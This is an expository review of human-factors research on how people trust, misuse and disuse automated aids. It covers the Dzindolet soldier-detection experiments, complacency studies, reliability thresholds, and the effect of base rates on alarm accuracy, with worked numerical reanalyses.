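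Gao and Lee built a fuller version of this rule, in which trust closes half the gap at each step. The operator switches between automatic and manual control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. Their model also gives a less pessimistic prediction for automation the operator cannot observe, because her belief about it drifts slowly back towards her initial expectation. In simulation, operators who could observe the automation while working by hand behaved like those who could not until it recovered from its faults, after which they were quicker to rely on it again. Gao and Lee think this may be why trust failed to recover fully in Lee and Moray's plant while participants in other experiments went back to automation without delay. The explanation is plausible, but those experiments also differed in other ways, and a simulation cannot rule out those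 differences as the cause.

Gao and Lee checked the model against data from 24 people who had run a version of the plant for an experiment by See. It explained between 74 and 79 per cent of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They had chosen some of its settings by searching for a good fit, and they accept that a good fit is not enough to establish the model. The threshold does account for why operators almost always used automatic control either throughout a four-minute trial or not at all. Gradual changes in trust can therefore produce sudden changes in behaviour, and recorded reliance may not change while trust is falling.

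See's experiment also suggests a practical remedy. Every trial began under automatic control, so even operators who preferred to work by hand regularly saw how well the automation performed.

The loop can also magnify small differences between people. An operator who starts with slightly more trust may switch the automation on, see it work and trust it more, while a colleague who starts with slightly less may never try it. Lee and See suggest this may be why people in the same experiment differ so much. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, raise a similar possibility for groups. On a long mission, such as one into deep space, small early disturbances might lead trust within a team to quite different endpoints. Researchers usually assume that this trust converges over time, but their studies last only hours or days.

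### Complacency

High trust can also reinforce itself by changing how closely people monitor automation. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that they checked distrusted automation more often. Users can therefore miss occasional faults in a trusted aid and continue to trust it. Researchers call such poor monitoring "complacency."

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to monitor automation while they did other tasks. Participants whose automation was equally reliable throughout missed more failures than those whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability. Steady performance seems to have given the first group little reason to keep checking. Having other tasks also mattered. In a 1989 experiment by Thackray and Touchstone, in which monitoring was the only task, participants caught almost every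 failure.

Researchers got the same findings as in 1993 when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. They repeated it because critics could object that the original participants were inexperienced or that the automation failed unrealistically often.

Missing a failure does not prove that someone trusted the automation too much, however. Moray argued in 2003 that operators may be balancing what they lose by looking against the chance of finding something wrong. Suppose a display is wrong on one look in 1,000, and operators lose 100 times as much by overlooking the error as by looking. Each look then saves, on average, a tenth of what they lose by looking, so a sensible operator would look less often and miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often people should have looked, and count their looks as well as the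 failures they missed.

A general readiness to trust automation does not seem to be the cause either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency, then had them monitor automation whose reliability stayed constant. High scorers detected 53.4 per cent of the failures and low scorers only 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they observe, but say the idea needs more study.

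Giving people some of the work back may help them notice when automation fails. In a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. After the system returned engine monitoring to them for ten minutes, they were substantially better at detecting later automation failures. This fits the loop, since people who have just done a job by hand have fresh information about it. The change may also have reminded them to look at the engine display.

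### How reliable an aid has to be

Trust falls as an aid becomes less reliable, and some experiments suggest that it falls much faster below a certain point. Lee and See collected three estimates of that point. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh put it at 90 per cent reliability, Kantowitz and colleagues at 70 per cent, and Fox at 60 per cent. Lee and See concluded that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse, because trust also depends on when failures happen, their consequences and what people expected.

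*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, describes a later experiment by Yu and colleagues in which trust fell steadily when an aid was 70 per cent reliable but not when it was 80 or 90 per cent reliable. All the participants had begun with 30 trials on a perfect aid, which may have raised their expectations. People who had never seen it perform perfectly might have accepted 70 per cent, so the result does not establish a general threshold between 70 and 80 per cent.

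Rittenberg and colleagues also cite evidence that an aid must be about 70 per cent reliable to be useful. Usefulness is a separate question from trust, because people can distrust an aid that would help them. A usefulness threshold cannot be universal either, since it depends on how well the person would do alone.

Trust depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. In the plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. If a gauge always reads five degrees too high, its user can subtract five. Riley found that people will rely on faulty automation if they learn about the fault beforehand. Trusting such an aid can be reasonable, because someone who can correct for its fault gets more from it than its raw accuracy would suggest. People's expectations of an aid also change how they react to its errors, which Dzindolet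 and colleagues tested directly.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that earlier research found failures lower trust more than successes raise it. Lee and See write that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. This can be rational. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, its user already expects a correct answer, so an error provides more information than another success.

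### When reliability rises or falls

Most of these experiments used automation that worked well and then failed. Rittenberg and colleagues also studied automation that started badly and improved, as a machine-learning system might when it gets more data. Their participants played geologists testing soil. On each trial an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange", and then an image of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds. The participants had to decide which colour covered more of the image, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49.

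In the first experiment, 98 participants each completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For one group the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but not whether it was rising or falling.

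Trust fell in the group whose aid was getting worse, but also in the group whose aid was getting better. In a second experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent, and trust increased. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable system, and advise against introducing automation until it is reliable enough. An earlier study by Fox and Boehm-Davis also found that low reliability at the start left people with less trust and reliance even after the automation had improved.

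Participants saw the aid's recommendation on every trial, so disuse could not have kept them from noticing its improvement. But nobody told them whether the aid was right. They could only compare its recommendation with their own impression of the image, which for many people would have been a poor guide. If a person is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time would agree with an aid that is right half the time on 50 per cent of trials, and with a perfect aid on only 60 per cent, so the perfect aid would still seem wrong on two trials in five. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would see agreement rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

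This might also explain their finding that the aid's reliability influenced trust more among participants who were more confident in themselves, provided those participants were also more accurate. It does not explain why starting at 70 per cent made such a difference, since a weak judge would barely notice the starting reliability either. First impressions probably played a part. The experiments cannot show whether a bad start would do the same lasting damage if people learned after each trial whether the aid had been right. Many workplaces eventually provide that feedback, so telling people the aid's results might be an alternative to delaying its introduction.

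Even when people's trust follows an aid's reliability, they may not perform better. Rittenberg and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Merritt, Lee and colleagues in which an aid's reliability varied between 80 and 95 per cent. The calibration of people's trust had little relation to their task performance or to how many failures they detected. One possible reason is that following the aid was the best choice at every level of reliability, as it would be for anyone who was right less than 80 per cent of the time without it.

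### Automation that responds to the person

In the 2004 model, a person learns about a machine whose capability may change. The model assumes that the machine's behaviour does not depend on what the person thinks of it. Chiou and Lee's revision, printed in 2023, drops that assumption. They argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting rather than try to maximise or even calibrate trust. To do this, they want automation to be responsive, meaning that it adjusts to the people it works with and helps resolve conflicts between their goals and its own.

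The change makes more sense for a language model than for a pump controller. A user can tell a chatbot that its answer missed the point, and the reply is evidence of how it handles correction as well as how accurate it is. Chiou and Lee's paper is a review and does not test whether responsive automation leads to better decisions. A chatbot that gave in to every objection would be highly responsive, but it would also drop correct answers when its user was wrong. People who judged it by its responsiveness could trust it more for giving in, so they would still need a way to find out how often it was right.

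## What Dzindolet and colleagues found when people saw an aid err

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and her colleagues studied what people do once they know an aid is sometimes wrong. Her main collaborators were Linda Pierce of the Army Research Laboratory and Hall Beck of Appalachian State University. Their participants were students, and the task changed little between experiments.

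### The task

Dzindolet and colleagues showed each participant about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest had none. After each slide, participants decided, with no time limit, whether a soldier had been there, then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

The researchers told participants that the aid, called a "contrast detector", was a computer routine that rapidly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. If the scan indicated that a soldier was probably present, the word "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, the word "absent" appeared with a green one. The instructions described false alarms and misses as equally serious. This simplifies the scoring but removes a choice that soldiers face, since firing at nobody and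 missing an enemy rarely have equally serious consequences.

### What people expected of the aid

In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told half the participants that they would see the contrast detector's answers before giving their own, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's answers. They warned both groups that this help was not perfect, and asked how many errors to expect in the next 200 slides. The first group predicted an average of 14.19 errors for the machine, or 93 per cent accuracy. The second group predicted an average of 46.17 for the human, or 77 per cent accuracy. Someone who guessed on every slide would make about 100 errors.

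Dzindolet and colleagues call this expectation about machines a bias toward automation. It differs from "automation bias", Mosier and Skitka's term for the habit of using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Dzindolet and colleagues think people would use a human adviser's answers as a shortcut too.

High expectations of a machine can be correct. A program that scans photographs might well beat a student who has less than a second to look. But the participants had almost no evidence for or against this. A 1973 study by Halpin and colleagues had found that people tended to start with negative expectations of automation, so the participants' optimism may be specific to this task or to students of the late 1990s.

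### Advice before the decision

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet (2001) reports an experiment in which 91 students viewed 226 slides. Some worked alone. The others saw an aid's answer before giving their own. The aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers told these students early on how accurate it was.

The researchers measured misuse as the probability that a participant was wrong when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a participant was wrong when the aid was right. Misuse was .27 and disuse was .13, and misuse was higher at every level of reliability. They concluded that people were more likely to err by relying on the aid than by ignoring it.

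The two figures do not support that conclusion, because the misuse score goes up whenever the aid influences its user, for better or worse. In an invented example, an aid is right on 180 of 200 slides. Its user is right 80 per cent of the time on her own, whether or not the aid is right, and she cannot tell when it is wrong. The table shows her scores if she never follows the aid, follows it half the time or always follows it.

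| How often she follows the aid | "Misuse": her error rate when the aid is wrong | "Disuse": her error rate when the aid is right | Her errors in 200 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | .20 | .20 | 40 |
| On half the slides, picked at random | .60 | .10 | 30 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0 | 20 |

Her best policy is to follow the aid every time, and the rational decision maker whom Dzindolet and colleagues use as their standard would do the same. Yet this policy results in the highest possible misuse score, 1.00. She would get the same score by always following an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, which really would be misuse, because the score doesn't depend on how good the aid is or how good she is without it.

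Together, the two scores measure the aid's influence. In the table, the gap between them is 0, .50 and 1.00, exactly the share of slides on which she followed the aid. The published gap is .14. On the same simple assumptions, the students followed the aid on about 14 per cent of slides, used their own judgment on the rest, and were wrong on about 15 per cent of those.

If that is roughly what happened, students with the best aid gave it far too little weight. They would have made about 29 errors in 200 slides, compared with 30 if they had ignored the aid and 20 if they had always followed it. Students with the worst aid would have made 37 errors instead of 30 by following it just as often, so "misuse" accurately describes what they did.

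This reconstruction is crude because it applies average figures to all three groups and treats the scores as plain error rates, although the researchers calculated them partly from the confidence ratings. The students may also have followed the aid mainly when they were unsure, which is a better policy than following it at random. If the aid tended to fail on the hardest slides, people would have made more errors on those slides even without looking at its answers.

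Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that participants relied more on the more reliable aids, a result that is less sensitive to the choice of index. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time warrants much more reliance than one that is right 60 per cent of the time, so this is a failure of what Lee and See call resolution. The researchers suggest that the timing of the information may explain the result, and that participants might have taken reliability into account if they had received feedback after every slide.

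### Advice after the decision

In experiments published in 1999, the group reversed the order, so participants gave their answer and confidence rating before seeing the contrast detector's answer. After all 200 slides, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the aid had made. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer.

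Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In another 1999 study, Moes and colleagues found that 67 per cent of students chose to ignore an aid after hearing that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

This is disuse, since participants had the figures and turned down the better option. But they gave up little money by doing so. With ten trials at 50 cents each, a student who was right 80 per cent of the time could expect $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from those of an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. Many people would give up 50 cents' worth of cafeteria food to be judged on their own work, and their choice is weak evidence of what they would do if an error could kill someone.

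Dzindolet and colleagues compared the two sets of experiments. Participants misused the aid when they saw its advice before answering and disused it when they saw the advice afterwards. The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, which can affect an answer only if the advice arrives before the person has given one. They call this indirect evidence, with good reason, because the experiments differed in more than the timing of the advice. When the advice came first, participants could weigh it against their own impression on every slide, and the researchers inferred reliance from the errors. When it came afterwards, participants made a single all-or-nothing choice, with coupons at stake.

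There may be no reversal to explain. If the misuse score measures influence, the students who saw a good aid's advice first may also have underused it, as the later students did when they refused to be paid for its answers. To test whether order matters, an experimenter would have to change the order but keep the same measure of reliance.

### Perceived utility

According to Dzindolet and colleagues, people's reliance on an aid depends on how reliable they think it is compared with how reliable they think they would be without it. They call the result of this comparison the aid's perceived utility, which is high when people rate the aid above themselves and low when they rate it below. People misuse an aid when they overestimate its utility and disuse it when they underestimate it.

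This model differs from theories based only on the aid because it includes how people compare the aid with themselves. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, for instance, defined trust as the perceived probability that a system will be reliable in a given situation. Dzindolet and colleagues object that this probability has no bearing on whether a person uses the aid until the person has a standard to compare it with. For them, as for Lee and Moray, that standard is the person's view of their own ability.

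People can misjudge both their own accuracy and the aid's. They tend to overrate themselves, and Dzindolet and colleagues cite research in which people exaggerated their share of a group's work and the number of tasks they could finish in a given time. People first judge the aid by a stereotype of machines, which in these experiments was very favourable. Suppose a student is right 80 per cent of the time but believes she is right 88 per cent of the time. Her aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and she initially expects 93, so she would choose it. If she then notices some of its errors and lowers her estimate to 85, she will prefer her own judgment even though the aid is still more accurate.

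The model may also explain why people do not always use a more reliable aid more. Improving an aid changes their choice only if it leads them to judge the aid better than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues apply this to the monitoring experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, where people overrelied on automation with constant accuracy, whether it was right 87.5 per cent or 56.25 per cent of the time. This explanation is possible, but checking it would require asking participants to estimate both the aid's accuracy and their own. Without those estimates, the model can fit almost any result, because some pair of beliefs would always account for it.

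If people disuse an aid because they misjudge its performance, feedback should reduce disuse. It did in a 2000 experiment by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce, who told participants about the contrast detector's superior performance after each slide, after all 200, or both. But most of the students in the 1999 experiments had also received the totals and still chose to rely on themselves, so they must have had other reasons.

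### The reasons participants gave

The researchers asked participants to justify their choice in writing. In one of the 1999 experiments, only 23 per cent wrote that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves, which is the answer the perceived utility model would lead one to expect.

Another group had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did. Of these, 71 per cent explained that they would not earn more by relying on it. They were right, so their choice was not disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues were puzzled that these participants chose to rely on themselves when the choice did not affect their reward. They suggest that relying on oneself gives a feeling of control, and cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's finding that people often behave illogically to keep an illusion of control. The participants did not give this reason. Since the two options were equal, a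 slight preference would have been enough to decide between them.

Other participants felt they ought to rely on themselves. One wrote that being paid for her or his own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". Of the participants whose aid was human, 24 (44 per cent) gave such reasons, compared with 9 (17 per cent) of those whose aid was automated. People apparently felt worse about profiting from another student's work than from a program's. In a workplace, the same feeling might appear as professional pride, but earning coupons for test answers is a special case, because students learn early not to hand in someone else's answers.

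Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sort the causes of bad choices into three kinds. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option exist. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how useful one of them is. In an action error, the operator knows which option has the lower expected outcome and picks it anyway.

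Recognition errors were unlikely in the coupon experiments because the researchers showed participants both options. Telling people the totals should have prevented most appraisal errors, although a student could still have believed that her bad results were a fluke. Many of the remaining choices look like action errors, but they are errors only if coupons are all that matters. A student who values earning the reward herself has chosen sensibly by her own standards. Appalachian State University's list of Beck's publications includes a 2009 experiment on how competition between humans and machines affects "intent errors", which seems to be a later name for roughly what are called action errors here.

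Better information can reduce disuse that comes from an appraisal error, but not disuse by people who already accept that the aid is better.

### Machines compared with human partners

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) used the soldier task to compare reliance on automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Participants preferred to rely on themselves over either kind of aid. They favoured automated aids over human aids in questionnaires, but were more likely to disuse the automated ones.

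To reconcile the two, the researchers assumed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general belief that machines perform almost without error. On this account, people think well of an automated aid until it makes errors. The errors stand out because they contradict this belief, and people lower their opinion of the aid more than they would of a human partner, whom they never expected to be perfect.

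The schema fits the low number of errors that participants expected from the machine, but the researchers only inferred it from the mismatch. Participants' average expectation of 14 errors in 200 was also short of perfection. Many people could have expected almost no errors and a few a great many. If most people instead expected about 14, an aid that made 14 errors should not have shocked them. Another explanation is that people forgive a human partner who may have blinked, but assume that a program will repeat its errors. Moral scruples cannot explain the result, because participants felt them more often about human aids, which should have made human aids less popular.

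### Effort and stakes

Dzindolet and colleagues built these ideas into a wider framework in which thinking, social attitudes and motivation all affect reliance. They classed automation bias as part of thinking, and trust, the wish for control and the sense of obligation as social attitudes. They based the motivation part on research into why people work less hard in groups, treating the aid as the other member of the group.

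The motivational part uses James Shepperd's theory that people make an effort if they think it is needed, that the group's success will bring a reward, and that the reward is worth the trouble. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty, people who listed uses for a knife made less effort in groups of nine, but people who listed uses for a detached doorknob did not, presumably because the harder task made each person's ideas seem necessary. In one of Shepperd's own experiments, people produced less when a good performance gave them only a slim chance of a prize. By analogy, people who think an aid is better than they are should feel dispensable and leave the work to it. Tiredness, boredom and other tasks should have the same effect, because they make doing the work oneself more of a burden.

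The framework is less clear about high stakes. Large rewards and penalties should make people work harder and so rely less on the aid, which will sometimes be disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore expect disuse to be the bigger problem in combat, and they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But when they discuss why coupons and course credit had not prevented disuse in the laboratory, they predict the opposite, that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced it. Both predictions could hold if higher stakes made people think harder about when to use the aid as well as work harder at the task, but the framework gives no way to tell when one effect would outweigh the other. The experiments did not vary the stakes, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

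The Gulf War interviews are also weak evidence of disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues do not report how well the systems worked, and a soldier who switches off a system that is wrong half the time is not disusing it.

### What happened to trust after errors

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) shifted their focus from reliance to trust in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with the same slides. In the first, according to *Human-Computer Etiquette*, edited by Hayes and Miller (2010), fifteen Cameron students gave their first impressions of a hypothetical aid they knew almost nothing about. They considered it trustworthy and reliable. The sample is very small, but the answers agree with the earlier predictions of 14 errors for a machine and 46 for a human.

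The researchers then studied people who had seen the aid fail. Its errors were obvious in some conditions, while in others participants learned of them only through feedback. Once participants had observed errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

Obvious errors can mislead people about whether they or an aid is more accurate. Suppose a student sees 120 of 200 slides clearly and gets them all right, but can only guess on the other 80 and gets 40 wrong. The aid makes 10 errors on the clear slides and 10 on the rest, half as many as she does in total. She catches all 10 of its errors on the clear slides. On the other 80, she cannot tell that it is right 70 times, because she does not know the answers. From what she can see, she is more accurate than the aid. Feedback on every slide would correct this impression, but it would also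 reveal the aid's other 10 errors, and a person who expected the aid to be nearly perfect might pay more attention to those than to her own 40.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, since anyone who expects 14 errors and sees 20 should think less of the aid. If the participants made a mistake, it was to let their trust fall below what a reliable aid deserved. Without a common scale for trust and capability, a questionnaire can show that they gave low ratings but not whether those ratings were too low. Dzindolet and colleagues called for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust.

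### Explaining why the aid might err

In the best-known result of the 2003 studies, participants who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more. A program that looks for human-like contrasts might, for example, mistake the shadow of a tree for a man. An error that people can explain is less alarming than an unexplained one, and it need not suggest that the whole program is broken.

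The same explanation raised reliance both on good aids and on aids that performed worse than the participants. Dzindolet and colleagues write in their abstract that trust and reliance rose "even when the trust was unwarranted". Knowing why errors happened didn't help people judge how many to expect, because good and bad detectors can both mistake a shadow for a soldier. In Lee and See's terms, trust increased without any gain in resolution.

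Whether such an explanation helps overall therefore depends on the aids people have. As an invented example, suppose a person makes 40 errors in 200 slides, a superior aid makes 20 and an inferior aid makes 80. Someone the explanation persuades to adopt the superior aid makes 20 fewer errors, while someone it persuades to adopt the inferior aid makes 40 more. If it persuades people equally often in both cases, it reduces total errors only if more than two-thirds of the aids are superior.

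A designer therefore has some reason to explain the errors of a good aid that people reject, but much less reason if the designer does not yet know how good the aid is. The studies did not test whether a different explanation, such as one describing the kinds of slide on which the aid usually fails, would have let people use the aid more selectively. They also did not follow participants long enough to see whether the extra trust would last through weeks of further errors. Later experiments on explanations from AI systems addressed the problem of telling right advice from wrong.

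### How later authors describe the result

The explanation result is easy to misremember as evidence that explanations improve calibration. For example, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, write that the 2003 paper shows that feedback about a system's limitations and the character of its errors "enables more appropriate calibration". They add that such feedback helps people avoid both overreliance and disuse.

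Half of this claim is defensible, because explaining the errors made people more willing to use reliable aids and so reduced disuse. But it also made them more willing to use inferior aids, which encourages overreliance. Feedback about performance did reduce disuse in the group's 2000 experiment, and Kim and colleagues may have confused that feedback with the explanation. But the aid in that experiment performed better than the participants, so the result cannot show that feedback prevents overreliance on a bad aid.

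Kim and colleagues also cite the 2003 paper to support the claim that seeing failures prompts people to recalibrate their trust. "Recalibrate" ordinarily suggests that trust becomes more accurate, but Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted reliable aids. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by defining recalibration as a difference in reported trust between people who saw an error and people who did not.

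The miscitation does not undermine their own findings, which don't depend on what explanations did in 2003. They had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions made an error that the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected. Errors lowered trust in the adviser, but trust in the AI did not rise when it visibly corrected them. The miscitation harms readers who take it as a reason to add explanations to a system of unknown quality, because the original result is a reason not to.

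### An aid that never missed a soldier

Most of the Dzindolet experiments cannot isolate the effect of false alarms, though writers on alarms often cite them as evidence about it. The contrast detector usually produced both false alarms and misses, and the researchers counted them together, so a fall in trust could have come from false alarms, misses or the total number of errors.

The group came closest to studying false alarms in an experiment with an aid that erred in only one direction. When the aid indicated that a soldier was absent, it was always right. When it indicated that one was present, it was right 67 per cent of the time, so all its errors were false alarms. Combat identification systems have a similar asymmetry. A gunner sends a microwave or laser signal at a potential target, and a returned signal identifies a friend. If no signal comes back, the target could be an enemy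 or a friend whose equipment has failed.

If half the slides contained a soldier, as in the other experiments, 200 slides would produce 100 correct reports of "present", 50 false alarms and 50 correct reports of "absent". The sensible way to use such an aid is to accept every "absent" and examine the slide closely whenever the aid reports "present". A person who is right 80 per cent of the time on every kind of slide would make 40 errors without the aid. Using it this way would prevent 10 errors on the 50 slides it reports as "absent" and leave her with 30.

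The participants did not get that benefit, and did worse than people who worked without an aid. Their error rate was .37 when the aid was wrong and .15 when it was right, but that difference alone would again show only that the aid had influenced them. The comparison with unaided people is much better evidence of misuse, because it shows that participants would have been better off without the aid. They seem to have accepted too many of its reports of "present".

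People whose aid often raised false alarms believed it too often rather than ignoring it, at least within one session. This is close to the opposite of the reaction people usually associate with false alarms. To find out whether false alarms do more damage than misses, an experimenter would also need a group whose aid made the same total number of errors, all of them missed soldiers.

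## Why an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time

The aid in Dzindolet's one-sided experiment caught every soldier but also raised an alarm on half of the empty slides. Because half the slides contained a soldier, two-thirds of its alarms were true. If one slide in 100 had contained a soldier, the same aid would have raised about 50 false alarms for every true one.

### The probability that an alarm is true

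Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate (the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm) and *f* the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that set it off). Of all events, a share *bh* are dangerous and trigger the alarm, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are harmless and trigger it anyway. So:

probability that an alarm is true = *bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 events, of which 10 are dangerous. The table shows the average results at two thresholds.

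| | Lower threshold: 95% hits, 5% false alarms | Higher threshold: 80% hits, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 49.5 | 9.9 |
| Missed dangers | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 45% |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.95% | 99.8% |

At the lower threshold, the aid correctly classifies 95 per cent of dangerous events and 95 per cent of harmless ones. Yet five of every six alarms are false, because harmless events outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. Raising the threshold makes an alarm much more likely to be true, but the aid then misses four times as many dangerous events.

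The effect of the base rate is easier to see in odds. Before the alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by *h*/*f*, which is 19 at the lower threshold, giving 19 to 99. True alarms would outnumber false ones at this base rate only if the hit rate were more than 99 times the false alarm rate. Even an aid that detected every danger would have to stay silent for about 99 per cent of harmless events.

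People find it hard to work out from percentages how often an alarm is right. Schuler's 2024 dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians had to work out the chance that a positive test was right. They answered correctly in 10 per cent of cases when the problems used probabilities, and in 46 per cent when they used counts of patients. Someone who hears only that an alarm is "95 per cent accurate" could easily expect 95 per cent of its alarms to be true.

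### When to act on an alarm

A person can be right to ignore an alarm that is probably false, depending on how harmful a miss would be. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, and suppose a miss does *k* times as much harm as a needless response. If a needless response does one unit of harm, ignoring the alarm does *pk* units on average, and responding does 1 − *p*. Responding is better when *k* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is the number of false alarms for each true one.

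At the lower threshold this ratio is 49.5/9.5, so acting on an alarm is justified only if a miss is at least about 5.2 times as harmful as a needless response. At the higher threshold, a miss needs to be only about 1.2 times as harmful. By the same rule, acting when the alarm is silent would make sense only if a miss were more than 1,881 times as harmful.

If a needless response does one unit of harm and a miss does three, an operator with the low-threshold aid should ignore every alarm. Doing so causes 30 units of harm per 1,000 events, while responding to every alarm would cause 51. With the high-threshold aid, she should respond to every alarm, which causes 15.9 units. An observer who only counted ignored alarms would accuse her of disuse in the first case, even though ignoring them did less harm than responding.

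Her low trust in a single alarm would also be well calibrated. In Lee and See's terms, trust with high functional specificity would be about 16 per cent for this aid's alarms and almost complete for its silence. If she trusted both at the aid's overall accuracy of 95 per cent, she would greatly overtrust the alarms. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance of danger from 1 per cent to 16 per cent.

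Operators can often check the evidence instead of simply obeying or ignoring an alarm. Schuler gives a rule, credited to Yang, for choosing among these three options, assuming that checking always reveals the truth. In the example with *k* = 3, if the loss from one needless response counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.48 from ignoring a low-threshold alarm and 0.84 from obeying it. Checking is therefore the best choice if the loss from checking is less than 0.48.

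Schuler compared this rule with the behaviour of 125 students who had to keep a moving circle on target while an aid warned them of threats in photographs. They scored an average of 3.97 points lower on the tracking task when they looked at the photographs, and a correct answer about the threat earned at most 5. By the rule, they should have obeyed every alarm if most were true and ignored every alarm if most were false, without ever looking. In the last 25 of their 100 trials, the five groups still checked between 40 and 65 per cent of alarms. But nobody had told them how reliable the aid was, and people may reasonably check an aid while learning about it. The 3.97 points may also overstate or understate the effect of looking, because the figure compares trials on which people chose to look with trials on which they chose not to.

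### The best threshold for the aid is not the best for the pair

Having a person check alarms changes the consequences of a false alarm, and therefore the best threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which an automatic monitor raises alarms and a person examines the data to confirm or reject them. Their result is evidence against the usual practice of choosing the threshold that gives the monitor alone the best hit and false alarm rates.

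An invented example shows why. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless response, which counts as one unit. If the aid acts alone, the higher threshold in the table is better, with 29.9 units of harm against 54.5 at the lower one (49.5 needless responses and half a miss). Now add an operator who examines every alarm and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the true ones. The lower threshold is now better, with 14.7 units of harm against 25.0, because the operator can reject most of the extra false alarms but cannot catch dangers the aid missed.

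This depends on how well she copes with 59 alarms instead of 18. The higher threshold becomes better again if the extra alarms tire her so much that she rejects more than about 16 per cent of the true ones, or if each look is more than a quarter as burdensome as a needless response. Sorkin and Woods likewise found that the whole system's performance depended heavily on how the person monitors, and recommended setting the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

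### The best a person and an aid can do together

The operator in that example looked only at events that triggered an alarm. If she can examine every event, she can combine the aid's output with her own impression. She should then need less evidence of her own to respond after an alarm and more after silence. With the low-threshold aid and *k* = 3, she should respond to an alarm if what she sees is at least 1.7 times as likely in a dangerous event as in a harmless one. That ratio should be at least 627 after silence and at least 33 with no aid.

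Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person could gain by doing this perfectly. They measured performance by sensitivity, or *d′*, which is how well a detector separates dangerous events from harmless ones, whatever its threshold. In the usual model, the evidence from each kind of event follows a bell curve, and *d′* is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that guesses has a *d′* of 0. The two settings in the table have values of about 3.3 and 3.2, so they are almost the same detector at two thresholds.

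For a person with sensitivity *d′*(H) and an aid with sensitivity *d′*(A), Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for the best combined sensitivity is:

*d′*(best) ≈ √[*d′*(H)² + *d′*(A)² − 0.3 × *d′*(H) × *d′*(A)]

If the person has a sensitivity of 1.5 and the aid 2.0, this gives √(2.25 + 4 − 0.9), or about 2.3. When dangerous and harmless events are equally common and the errors equally serious, the person alone would be right 77 per cent of the time, the aid alone 84 per cent, and the two together at most 88 per cent. The person therefore adds only about four right answers in 100 to what the aid would achieve alone, even if she weighs its advice perfectly.

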